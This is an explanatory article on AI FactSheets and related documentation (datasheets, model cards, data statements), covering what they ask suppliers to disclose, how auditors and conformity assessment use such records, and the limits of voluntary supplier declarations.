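# AI FactSheets: what documentation records about machine-learning systems and how auditors use it

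## Why machine-learning systems need written records

An AI FactSheet is a structured record of how a supplier built, tested, deployed and maintains a machine-learning model or a service that runs on one. Researchers at IBM proposed the format in 2018. In *FactSheets*, the journal version of that proposal, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues took the idea from the written assurances that suppliers in telecommunications, transport and other industries give about their products. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Courts, hospitals, lenders and employers use such software, and the people who rely on it often did not make it.

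### From raw data to a running service

Suppose a bank wants software that ranks loan applications by the risk of default. The bank could use records of past loans and who repaid them as examples, but someone has to decide which years and branches to include. For language datasets, *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) distinguishes the speakers who produced the words, the annotators who labeled them, and the curators who chose what to include. All of these people may be unavailable by the time anyone trains a model.

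*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model is usually developed and put into use. A business owner asks for the model and specifies its purpose, how to measure whether it works, and any limits, such as a threshold for bias or a list of suitable datasets. A data scientist selects and transforms the data, tries learning algorithms, tunes their settings, and repeats these steps until a candidate model meets the owner's requirements. Often an independent model validator then tests the candidate, perhaps on different data, and measures the owner's metrics again. If the validator approves, an AI operations engineer puts the model into use and monitors it. When the metrics worsen, the engineer tells the others, and the model may go back to the data scientist.

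The people who work on a machine-learning model each learn things that the others don't. The curator knows which records were left out of the dataset, and the data scientist knows which rows she dropped and which approaches she abandoned. The validator has seen how the model handles cases it wasn't trained on. The operations engineer is the only one still watching the model in its ninth month of use, when the applicants have started to change. Unless they write down what they know, it may be lost when they leave.

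Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) report in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* that 74% of respondents to their anonymous online survey said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model on it. Some 59% relied mainly on experience and what they had taught themselves. A survey of that kind is weak evidence about a whole profession, but the answers are consistent with the complaint, common in papers of the time, that no standard existed.

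The pipeline yields three things that a person might want to document. A dataset is a collection of examples. A model is the function that training produces from those examples. It turns an input into an output and usually has many numerical settings. An AI service is a function that customers call, usually over the internet, and it may combine several models. Arnold and colleagues describe a service that translates speech in one language into speech in another. It contains a speech recogniser, a translation model, a speech synthesiser and possibly a model that detects tone. The customer sends and receives audio without seeing these components.

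### What the source code leaves out

A patient programmer can read an ordinary program and work out what it will do. Arnold and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say that ordinary software comes with design documents, flowcharts and test plans and that AI services have none of these, since a team can write a test plan for an AI service. But they are right that the code is a poor guide to what an AI service will do. The code that trains a credit model can be almost the same as the code that trains a model to sort fruit. The models differ because they are trained on different data, which determines thousands or billions of numerical settings that nobody can interpret by reading them.

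Bender and Friedman recount a case that the researcher Robyn Speer reported in 2017. A system for judging whether a review was favourable rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other food with similar star ratings. The system used numerical representations of words learned from a large body of text, in which the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. Nobody had written a rule about Mexican food, so reading the program would not have revealed the problem.

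So people have to learn about a model's behaviour by testing it, and a test result means little without an account of the test. What a supplier would like to report is the expected loss,

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)],

where f(x) is the model's output for an input x, y is the right answer, L is the cost of the gap between them, and E is the average over every case the model will ever meet. Nobody has every case. The supplier therefore takes n test cases and computes the average loss over those. As Arnold and colleagues point out, there was no standard for choosing L, nor for choosing the test cases.

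The choice of test data can greatly change a model's accuracy score. For example, a model that is right for 98% of people in one group and 67% of people in another scores 94.9% when tested on 900 people from the first group and 100 from the second, but 82.5% when tested on equal numbers from each. Gaps of this size do occur. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of three commercial programs for classifying gender from faces, which were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Even an average that was accurate when measured becomes outdated once the cases in use stop resembling the cases in training, a difference that engineers call dataset shift.

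### Buyers, sellers and lemons

A buyer who cannot inspect a product and does not know how the supplier tested it faces the problem that the economist George Akerlof described in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose half the used cars on sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons (American slang for bad cars) worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer no more than the average, $7,000, so owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car keep it. Buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price drops to $4,000. Good cars go unsold even though buyers would have paid more than the owners wanted.

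Arnold and colleagues fear the same for AI services, and the comparison fits fairly well. The suppliers employ data scientists, while the customers are mostly software developers, or businesses with nobody qualified to compare one service with another. Buying machine learning from outside providers is not rare. *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure that outside providers had developed and implemented 24% of machine-learning uses in UK financial services.

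Unlike the seller of a used car, who knows if it is a lemon, the supplier of a model may never have looked for its defects. Holland and colleagues observe that models often come under scrutiny only after deployment, when they may already have caused harm. A document with awkward questions can therefore be useful before any customer reads it, because someone at the supplier has to find the answers.

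Disclosure has an obvious weakness, because suppliers of poor services can write glowing descriptions too. Arnold and colleagues accept that suppliers may pick test conditions that flatter the service. They propose defining each metric so precisely that customers can reproduce the figures, which would spare suppliers the burden of third-party testing. This helps customers who have the skill and data to run the tests, but Arnold and colleagues also say that many businesses lack the skill.

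### Who vouches for a product

Other industries have long had established terms for this problem. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international standard for these terms, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The requirements have to come first and cover the right things. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. A safety standard that covers the cord but omits the heating element is no use for judging the pot. A requirement for a model's average accuracy could likewise omit something needed to judge the model.

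An audit is a systematic check against such requirements, in which someone gathers relevant information, evaluates it objectively and reports a finding. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, defines audit evidence as all the information the auditor uses, whether it comes from the auditor's own procedures or from elsewhere. By that definition, a supplier's FactSheet and the auditor's own rerun of the supplier's test both become audit evidence once the auditor uses them, though the rerun deserves more weight.

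ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, in force since May 2026, covers audits of how an organisation runs itself, but a company can have excellent procedures and still ship a bad model. The ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. A FactSheet contains both kinds of claim. "We tested on these 10,000 recordings" can be verified, while "suitable for emergency calls" has to be validated, which is usually harder.

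The final statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the supplier makes it, and certification if it comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an outsider whom the supplier controls, such as a hired consultant, still counts as the supplier's own, so it does not amount to certification.

Carnahan and Phelps say declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little damage, where the law punishes suppliers of non-conforming goods, or where someone can pull those goods from the market. Certification may give more confidence because the certifier has to be impartial and free of commercial pressure.

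American consumer law uses both approaches. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires a certificate for products that fall under its safety rules. For products intended mainly for children 12 or younger, the certificate must normally rest on tests by an outside laboratory that the commission has accepted. For general-use products, manufacturers may do the testing themselves. In a CPSC paper on the testing law, "supplier's declaration of conformity" appears as another name for this general certificate.

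Under the children's rule, a toy has third-party testing but a first-party declaration, in ISO/IEC terms. According to CPSC's *FAQs*, the laboratory only supplies the results, and the manufacturer or importer issues the certificate. Third parties have a larger role with radio transmitters. Carnahan and Phelps explain that government-approved private bodies certify the transmitters and later check samples, some of them from the market.

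The toy scheme has two features that a voluntary FactSheet lacks. First, a false certificate can bring civil and possibly criminal sanctions. Second, changes are easier to deal with. A maker of wooden cars who switches paint supplier has to test the new paint but not the axles. Retraining a model can shift all its settings at once, so the whole model may need to be tested again.

Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, and hoped peer pressure would lead people to expect them, as they expect the Energy Star label on an efficient appliance. The comparison somewhat weakens their case because Energy Star, though voluntary, as Carnahan and Phelps note, relies on independent certification, partly to keep consumers' trust.

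### The documents of 2018 and 2019

Several groups proposed standard documents for machine learning within about a year of one another, and most of them started with data. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their version for datasets has questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions cover, for example, whether the people in the data consented, what is missing and why, and who funded the dataset. Dataset creators are supposed to read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

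Bender and Friedman's data statements cover language data. They describe the variety of language, the age, gender, native language and other characteristics of speakers and annotators, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the reasons for choosing the texts. They have a long form for new datasets and a summary of 60 to 100 words for papers that reuse one. Earlier surveys of two conferences in the field had found that 33% to 81% of papers didn't name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

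The dataset nutrition label of Holland and colleagues has seven modules, and software can generate some of them, such as summary statistics and plots of how pairs of variables move together. Only the basic metadata module is compulsory. The prototype handled tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. Gebru and colleagues, by contrast, did not want datasheets automated, because filling one in by hand makes the creator think. Software can reliably count the missing values in a column but can't explain why they are missing, so there is a good case for using both software and manual entry.

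Datasheets have lasted best as a starting point for further work. *AI Data Development* (June 2025) turns their questions into a scorecard that awards 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. This scoring rewards clear writing, whether or not the statement is true. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats the datasheet as the existing standard and finds that it needs only a few more questions about security.

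Model cards describe the trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the evaluation data, the metrics and the results. Above all, they asked developers to report results by group and by combination of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired women, as secretaries, and Black people, in its factories, but missed that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Averages for women and for Black people would likewise have hidden how the company treated Black women. The requirements for training data are looser, and developers who cannot give details may supply a bare minimum.

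A FactSheet covers the whole service, including its purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the traceable history of its data, code and versions). Arnold and colleagues chose this level partly because the service is what a developer calls, and partly because safe components can combine into an unsafe system. In the speech translator, the recogniser might do well on clear recordings and the translation model on edited text, and each model card could report good results. Neither card would cover what happens when the recogniser makes mistakes on a noisy line and passes them to the translation model. The FactSheet complements the other documents and has a place to attach the datasheets of the test data. But a supplier that buys in a model needs facts about it from its maker, and may not be able to get them.

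## 2018–2019: the FactSheet proposal and the facts it asks for

Arnold and colleagues expected commercial pressure to make suppliers disclose facts about the models they sell. A company that sells a speech translator would want FactSheets from the makers of its components, much as retailers make demands on their suppliers, and a maker who refused might lose the sale. The company could then attach those FactSheets to its own.

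Michael Hind and six colleagues posted the first version of the FactSheet proposal in August 2018. VentureBeat reported that at the launch Aleksandra Mojsilovic of IBM Research compared FactSheets to the nutrition labels on food and thought they could give companies an edge over competitors. When IBM's research journal published the paper in the summer of 2019, it had 14 authors, with Matthew Arnold first. The appendix contains 40 main questions in five groups, and most have follow-ups. The questions were meant as a draft for suppliers, customers and standards bodies to debate.

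A preprint from February 2019 adds two sample FactSheets for imaginary services. One service checks fingerprints for a maker of electronic locks. The other, from a company called DataTrendly, forecasts which topics will become popular on social media. The samples are not evidence of how real suppliers behave, because Arnold and colleagues invented both, and they expected real suppliers to write much more. The samples do show what kinds of answer the form permits, including some weak ones.

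### What the service is for

The questions about purpose cover who the supplier is, what the service does, how customers should use the output, where the supplier has tested the service, and whether a person reviews the output before it is acted on. Few of the answers are numbers, but a good answer makes clear which uses the later numbers apply to, because an error rate measured for one use may be a poor guide to another.

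In the fingerprint sample, the supplier has tested the service only on call-centre employees, without any experts in the field. The supplier lists call centres and banks among past applications, and the output goes straight to the lock. A careful reader can infer from these answers that banks are relying on the service in untested conditions, although the supplier does not say so.

The same supplier warns customers not to use the service to investigate crimes, but says it has no procedure to stop them. Arnold and colleagues accept that a FactSheet cannot prevent misuse, but suggest that the contract between supplier and customer could build on it.

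### Basic performance

The main measure here is the expected loss, R(f), which a supplier can only estimate from a sample. The usual estimate is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where the n examples are held out, meaning that the developers kept them away from training. A model can do well on its training examples simply by memorising them. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R̂ is just the share of wrong answers. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, L is often the square of the error. The supplier can also give some mistakes a higher cost than others.

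When data are scarce, developers may use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into k parts, train the model k times, each time holding out a different part for testing, and average the k scores. Arnold and colleagues list this as one of several ways to estimate the loss.

Any such estimate has a margin of error. For a share of wrong answers, the standard error is √(R̂(1 − R̂)/n). A model that gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong has an estimated error rate of 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 3.6% and 6.4%. Two services with measured error rates of 5% and 6% on such a test may be equally accurate. The appendix has no question about this margin, which is a gap in a form meant for comparing services.

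Arnold and colleagues also ask the supplier to report each measure by group, such as age, gender or region, as far as privacy allows. Each group's result is calculated the same way, using only that group's cases. Results for small groups can be imprecise. For example, five errors among 50 people give a measured error rate of 10%, but the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

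The fingerprint supplier gives more figures here than anywhere else. A matching program usually scores how alike two prints are and accepts the pair if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more rightful users. The supplier reports an "equal error rate" of 3.7%, which means that at one threshold the service lets in 3.7% of strangers and turns away 3.7% of rightful users. When the threshold is set to let in at most 1% of strangers, the service turns away 6.0% of rightful users. When it is set so that no stranger in the test gets in, the service turns away 12.4%.

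The supplier also names a measure for letting in at most one stranger in 1,000, but gives no result for it. The result must lie between 6.0% and 12.4%, and a bank would probably want the exact figure. The supplier doesn't give the threshold that the live service uses either, so customers can't tell which of these figures, if any, applies to them.

The test prints come from a public collection, published in 2002, that also appears in the list of training data. The supplier reports using a held-out set, which may well be true, but the FactSheet doesn't contain enough detail for a reader to confirm that the test prints were kept out of the training data.

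DataTrendly's answer is less detailed. It names several ways of measuring forecast error, but the only result in its FactSheet is a maximum delay of two seconds. Readers have to look up the error figures in the company's annual reports.

### Safety

Safety, as Arnold and colleagues use the word, covers harm that nobody intended. It depends on the risk that tests have measured and also on what nobody knows because the tests didn't cover it. Dataset shift is the main source of the second problem. Its cost is the difference

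R_use(f) − R_test(f),

where R_use is the expected loss on the cases the service meets in use and R_test is the loss on cases like those in the test. A supplier cannot measure R_use before anyone uses the service. It can, however, test the model on data that differ in known ways, from another region or a later year, and report how much worse the model does.

A customer can also estimate R_use from results by group. It is the sum of p × R over all the groups, where p is a group's share of the customer's users, provided the error rate within each group stays the same. The fingerprint supplier expects worse results for people who do manual work, because they often have cuts on their hands. Suppose the error rate were 2% for office workers and 10% for manual workers. A call centre where 5% of the staff do manual work would have an error rate of 2.4%, while a factory where 80% do would have one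 of 8.4%. The supplier hasn't published the two rates, so the factory's manager can't calculate this before buying.

This method fails if a change affects everybody at once. The supplier warns that a different type of fingerprint sensor would lead to "extremely poor performance" but again gives no figure, and a customer could not estimate one from what it knows about its workforce.

The questions about fairness cover whether the supplier checked its data and its model for bias, which definition of bias it used, and what it did about any bias it found. For Arnold and colleagues, fairness means that some measure of risk is about equal across groups defined by attributes such as race, gender, caste or religion. They also mention the 80% rule, which is about outcomes. It uses the ratio

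(share of group A that gets the good outcome) / (share of group B that gets it),

where B is the group that does better. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. They add that no such threshold applies regardless of context, and that some definitions of fairness provably conflict.

For example, suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 30 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay it. A perfect model approves exactly those 80 people. It is fair by the standard of equal error rates, because it makes no errors in either group, but the ratio of approval rates is 30/50 = 0.6. To reach 0.8, the bank would have to approve 10 people in group A who won't repay, or refuse 13 in group B who would. If a supplier reports only that the model "passed a fairness check", the reader can't tell which definition of fairness it met.

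In the sample FactSheet for a fingerprint service, the supplier tested the service on its own employees and other office workers in the building, and saw no systematic differences by age, sex or skin tone. Elsewhere it admits that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour, problems that a test on office workers would not have found.

Other safety questions concern consent, opting out, and redress for anyone the service harms. The fingerprint supplier took its training prints from public collections without looking into them further, and it offers no redress. Further questions cover explainability, including who the explanations are for and whether anyone has tested them on people. Arnold and colleagues define no measure of explainability and suspect that a satisfactory one may never exist.

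### Security

The security questions deal with deliberate harm. An attacker may make the model give a wrong answer by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker may also add bad examples to the training data, or send a service many inputs and extract private data from its answers. The supplier should describe how someone could attack or abuse the service, how it stores customers' data, and what it would do after a breach.

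Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its correct outputs when someone alters the inputs to mislead it. One measure is the expected loss under the worst small change:

R_adv(f) = E[max L(f(x + d), y)],

where d is a change to the input and the maximum covers every change no larger than some limit ε. For an image, ε might be the most that an attacker may alter the brightness of any pixel.

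Testers usually can't find the worst change, so they run known attacks and count the successes. If a model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and an attack raises that to 40%, the worst case is at least 40%, and a stronger attack might reach 70%. A good answer therefore includes the error rate, the attacks used and the limit ε. A mathematical proof that no change within the limit can succeed would be better evidence, but Arnold and colleagues judged such proofs impractical in 2019.

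Neither sample meets this standard. The fingerprint supplier names two kinds of attack, cites the paper that describes the method, and reports that its service passed. One attack is hill climbing, in which an attacker repeatedly alters a fake print and keeps each change that raises the matching score. The supplier doesn't say how many attempts it made or what counted as passing. DataTrendly answers "Yes" to the question about adversarial attacks and then describes a filter for bad feedback from users. The filter might protect against poisoned training data, but DataTrendly reports no test of it.

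### Lineage, written for auditors

According to the appendix, its lineage questions cover details that a third party might need in an audit, for instance after actual or suspected harm. Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a loan in March, and the applicant complains in October, after the bank has retrained the model four times. An auditor who tests the October model learns little about the refusal. To check whether she can reproduce it, she needs the March model, its settings, and the application exactly as the service received it. With the training data and test results from that time, she can also investigate whether the bank should have known about a fault.

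Arnold and colleagues accordingly want an auditor to be able to determine

- the exact version of the service in use at any past moment
- how many times the supplier had retrained it, and what triggered each retraining
- the training data and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training) for each round
- how accuracy and safety measures had changed over time
- what feedback the service had received.

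When several companies have built parts of the service, each may hold only part of this history.

The questions in the appendix don't cover everything on the list. They cover the training data, the hyperparameters, the date of the latest update, and how often the supplier updates the model, but not the dates when each version was in use or the reason for a retraining. A supplier could answer every lineage question in full and the auditor still couldn't identify the March model. Even with a perfect description of the model, she couldn't rerun it unless the bank had also kept the model itself.

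### Versions, additions and blanks

The rules for keeping the record would fill part of this gap. Any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet. The supplier can add new test results but cannot remove old ones, and earlier versions stay as they were. If each version has a date, the auditor can find the one that applied in March. Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in most of the record as developers worked. They also thought suppliers might post FactSheets to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter.

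Under these rules, a supplier can't quietly delete a bad result after a complaint, but it can leave the result out from the start. Suppose a supplier tests a model with a true error rate of 5% on ten separate samples of 1,000 cases. By luck alone, the lowest of the ten measured error rates will average about 3.9%, and the supplier could enter only that one without deleting anything. To close this gap, suppliers would have to register each test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, but the proposal doesn't require that.

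DataTrendly builds a new model for every customer query, so the versioning rule, taken literally, would require a new FactSheet each time. DataTrendly instead updates its FactSheet with the service, about every six months. This is sensible, but it means the FactSheet doesn't show which model produced a particular forecast.

Suppliers may also answer a question with "N/A", for not applicable, or "Proprietary", for information they withhold, usually for competitive reasons. The fingerprint supplier answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors the service as conditions change, how it trained the models, and when it last updated them. (It gives the date of the current version, April 2010, in another answer.) It does mention that an employee visits customers every quarter and tests a few people, but the results are confidential. The reader learns nothing about any other monitoring, because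 a supplier could write "Proprietary" whether its monitoring was excellent or nonexistent.

This brings back the used-car problem. If suppliers lost nothing by disclosing, good ones would do so, and buyers could treat silence as bad news. But any supplier, good or bad, can answer only "proprietary" on the form and have a respectable excuse for silence. Arnold and colleagues suggest a compromise for the supplier of a fraud detector, who could keep the algorithm secret but name its general type and show sample outputs with explanations, though the form does not require this.

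An answer of "N/A" can also hide relevant information. DataTrendly gives it for four of the six questions about changing data, including the one about performance on data the model hasn't seen. The company says it builds a new model for each query. But forecasts are always about unseen data, so that question applies to DataTrendly more than to most suppliers.

### Could precise metrics replace outside testers?

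Arnold and colleagues hope that standard metrics and test conditions will let customers check suppliers' figures themselves, making third-party testing unnecessary. Their argument depends on suppliers reporting honestly because they expect customers to check. In slides on software security, NIST argues similarly for self-attestation, because others can verify or challenge a supplier's claim if it is public.

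An exact definition isn't always enough to repeat a test, though. The fingerprint supplier says outsiders can verify its results through the interface customers use, but that interface returns only a match or a non-match. A tester needs the underlying scores to vary the threshold and find the equal error rate. Hiding the scores is probably good security, since hill-climbing attacks depend on them, but without them nobody outside the company can reproduce the rate it reports.

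DataTrendly lets customers check its forecasts for any topic. Everyone else gets a set of the year's popular topics, which the company compiles at the end of the year. This set can leave out topics that DataTrendly wrongly predicted would become popular. A forecaster with many false alarms could therefore score very well on it, even if the error measures are precisely defined.

Results can also depend heavily on how the tester connects a model to the test. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of puzzle games. ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software that runs the model through the test, which lets the model keep notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. In October, the news site EconoTimes (2026)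 reported that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

OpenAI had a serious argument for using its own setup. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and compress earlier context. A standard test can also understate what a model can do. A customer needs both scores and a description of each setup, and in this case an outside body recorded both scores.

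Experience with electrical goods gives another reason for doubt. The European Union let makers of many such products declare for themselves that they met its safety rules, and in 2008 the European Commission asked OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, to allow the same. OSHA refused and gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). Authorities from 15 EU countries had examined 226 portable lamps and found that 162 (72%) failed at least one technical requirement and 74 had serious hazards. In many cases the declaration or technical file was missing or didn't match the lamp.

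The authorities had chosen lamps partly because of earlier complaints about them, so 72% is not a reliable estimate for electrical goods in general. OSHA also found no sound statistics comparing injuries under the two systems. The lamp results support the narrower conclusion that suppliers can ignore a detailed standard when nobody checks a product before sale.

Precise metrics would make outside tests cheaper and easier to compare, but someone competent would still have to run them, and Arnold and colleagues concede that many customers lack the expertise. The supplier's declarations of conformity on which they modeled FactSheets have similar limits. According to NIST's *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, which they cite for the definition, the manufacturer chooses where to test, and such declarations may not be appropriate where technical infrastructure is lacking or where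 they would compromise health or safety. In 2019 there were no agreed tests for most of what a FactSheet covers.

### From voluntary declarations to certification

Arnold and colleagues proposed starting with voluntary FactSheets, mainly because suppliers and customers needed time to settle which questions to include and because compulsory paperwork might restrict suppliers' freedom to innovate. They also observed that industries that require outside validation tend to be mature, and people in them are confident that meeting the requirements makes a product safer. Imposing outside validation on a young industry, when the requirements might turn out to be wrong, could hold the industry back for little gain.

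"FactSheets: Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity" expected customers' preferences and peer pressure to make FactSheets a requirement in practice. Third-party certification might follow, but probably only for the highest stakes, regulated business processes and enterprise applications, and public-sector applications.

The history of Energy Star, their example of a label that spread through such pressure, is less encouraging than they suggest. For its first 18 years the programme relied mostly on manufacturers' own claims. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, set up four fake companies and submitted 20 fake products. Fifteen won approval, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme rejected two and hadn't answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

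Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. The check worked in two of those cases, because a firm chosen by Energy Star carried it out. GAO did not examine the checks on products already in shops, so its test shows how easily a product could get the label through false claims, but not how many real products carried it wrongly.

In October 2010 the EPA (2010), which helps run the programme, told manufacturers that third-party certification would become compulsory from January 2011. Training slides from ENERGY STAR list the GAO investigation as part of the background to the change. ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification* explains that a product must now pass tests in a recognised laboratory and a review by a certification body before it can carry the label. When Hind and colleagues posted their proposal in 2018, joining ENERGY STAR was still voluntary,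 but participating manufacturers had not been able to certify their own products since 2011.

Arnold and colleagues mention one objection to voluntary schemes as such. They cite *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Nemitz, 2018) for the view that industry is welcome to take part, but its efforts should not stand in the way of legislation. Paul Nemitz, an official at the European Commission, argued more bluntly in Boston Global Forum's *The Human Imperative* (2023) that self-regulation and ethics alone were not enough for AI.

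The paper contains no direct reply. The lack of agreed tests is a good reason not to write error limits into law, but a weaker reason to let suppliers decide whether to publish anything. A law can require suppliers to disclose the tests they ran without dictating the results, and the EU later made documentation compulsory for some systems. Under the voluntary scheme, suppliers choose whether to issue a FactSheet and which questions to answer, and those with the worst results have the most reason to withhold information.

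## 2020: templates for different readers, and one completed FactSheet

In 2019 Arnold and colleagues published 40 questions as a draft for debate. A year later Richards and colleagues, five of the same 14 authors, proposed that each organisation design its own FactSheet templates, each with the questions that a particular kind of reader needs answered. By then they had created FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, for tasks such as translating text, forecasting the weather and predicting crop yields, and had concluded that no single list of questions would suit them all.

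### Seven steps to a template

A small FactSheets team inside the organisation runs the process. It usually goes back and forth between the steps.

1. Ask the readers what decisions they make, how much they know about data science and the subject, and what they need from a FactSheet.
2. Ask the people who build and run the model what they know that nobody else does, and which facts software could record for them.
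3. Write the template, and decide for each question whether a person or a tool will answer it.
4. Fill it in as a trial, to catch questions that readers won't understand and details that they will miss.
5. Have the people who did the work fill it in for a real model.
6. Have the readers go through that FactSheet item by item, as if they were using it in their job. They point out what is missing, superfluous or confusing, and rank the facts by importance.
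7. Start again for other readers, such as regulators, review boards or sales staff.

Richards and colleagues illustrate the steps with Priya, a data scientist, and Carmen, who validates Priya's model. Priya might report a score that is meaningful to her but not to Carmen. The researchers had found that developers tend to assume too much knowledge, and readers may not know what they need until someone helps them think it through. Richards and colleagues suggest starting with a half-hour conversation with one person in each role.

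A finished FactSheet takes longer. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2021) report in *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* that FactSheet creators in IBM spent up to 24 working hours on one, about half of it collecting readers' comments and revising. Three IBM teams trying the method liked it, and data scientists said that having a particular reader in mind helped them decide what to include. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because IBM tried its own method on its own staff and the paper has no comparison with FactSheets written without it. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) later studied a healthcare AI team that adopted the method.

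### A developer's template and an ethics board's

The first template that Richards and colleagues published has ten questions and is meant for software developers looking for a component in the Model Asset eXchange, IBM's open-source catalogue of models. They then imagine a developer who uses an object detector from the catalogue to build a repair service for a city. Residents send in phone photos of graffiti, broken glass or open hydrants, and the service dispatches the right crew. The city's ethics review board must judge whether the service is appropriate, so the board gets its own template, from which Richards and colleagues published eight questions.

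| Subject | Catalogue template, for a developer | Ethics board template |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the model is for, and in what domain | What the service does |
| Training and test data | A description of each | Details of each, including distributions |
| Model | Information about the model, inputs and outputs | Only the classes of model used |
| Performance | Accuracy, bias, robustness and domain shift | No question among the eight |
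| Weak points | Where the model does well and where it does poorly | Which inputs the service will handle poorly |
| Fairness | Bias, as one of the performance measures | Every possible issue, even if the data contain no protected attributes |
| Personal data | No question | Data handling, and compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| Explanation | Whether users can get one | No question among the eight |

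The board's template covers less about how the model works and more about the people it affects. It includes questions about personal data because someone could probably trace a phone photo to the phone's owner. The fairness question could reveal a problem that a developer might overlook. If crowded streets make damage harder to detect, the city may schedule more repairs in affluent areas, which are less crowded, even though the data doesn't include income.

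Oddly, the eight questions don't cover accuracy, though a board would surely want to know how often the service is wrong. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, which credits IBM's FactSheets in a footnote, does cover it. The form includes nearly everything in the catalogue template. Vendors must also say whether they obtained all their training data legally, whether customers can decline an update, and whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system for bias and accuracy.

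To guide vendors, the county attached a sample adapted from IBM's FactSheet for a model that classifies sounds. The sample answer on robustness is a table of results for an attack called HopSkipJump, with entries such as 887.0 and 5.5. Few purchasing officers will know whether those numbers are good. This supports tailoring templates to their readers, because a question written for developers can produce an answer that other readers can't use.

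### One standard form or many

A single form makes comparison easier. If one supplier reports its detector's accuracy on noisy images and a rival reports accuracy on blurred ones, a buyer can't rank the two detectors on either. A fixed list of questions also gives suppliers less room to avoid awkward subjects. A supplier whose detector fails in the dark has a reason to design a template that doesn't ask about lighting, and a buyer who sees only the finished FactSheet may not notice the omission. FactSheets are modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which means little if each supplier writes its own standard.

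Buyers who share a form may also have more bargaining power. According to City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors were hesitant when the city wanted more information about privacy and data use, and staff at other agencies had the same concerns. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and in March 2024 they published shared documents that included an AI FactSheet. The city describes the FactSheet as the "nutrition facts" of an AI system, and vendors are expected to supply it during procurement. The group, now called the GovAI Coalition, had over 850 member agencies by August 2025. A vendor can ignore one city's questions more easily than a form that hundreds of agencies share, but the membership figure doesn't show how many agencies insist on the form.

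Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, want a common scheme with scores. They rate the comparability of FactSheets as medium, and note that organisations adopt them in different ways and rarely attach scores. They drew up 217 items that a record might contain, based on existing guidance and the documentation of 240 widely used open-source projects. Their scoring relies partly on how often projects already report each item, which is practical but builds in developers' present habits. If hardly anyone reports failures in low light, for example, the scheme will give that item little weight.

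Richards and colleagues expect standards to emerge eventually and to be useful for some purposes, as nutrition labels are, but they argue that a short common form can't give everyone who works on a model the detail they need. A FactSheet in a regulated industry may exceed a hundred pages, while a startup that sells a sentiment-analysis component may need to state little more than the component's purpose, inputs and outputs. Some models need long sections on fairness, while others don't need to cover it at all.

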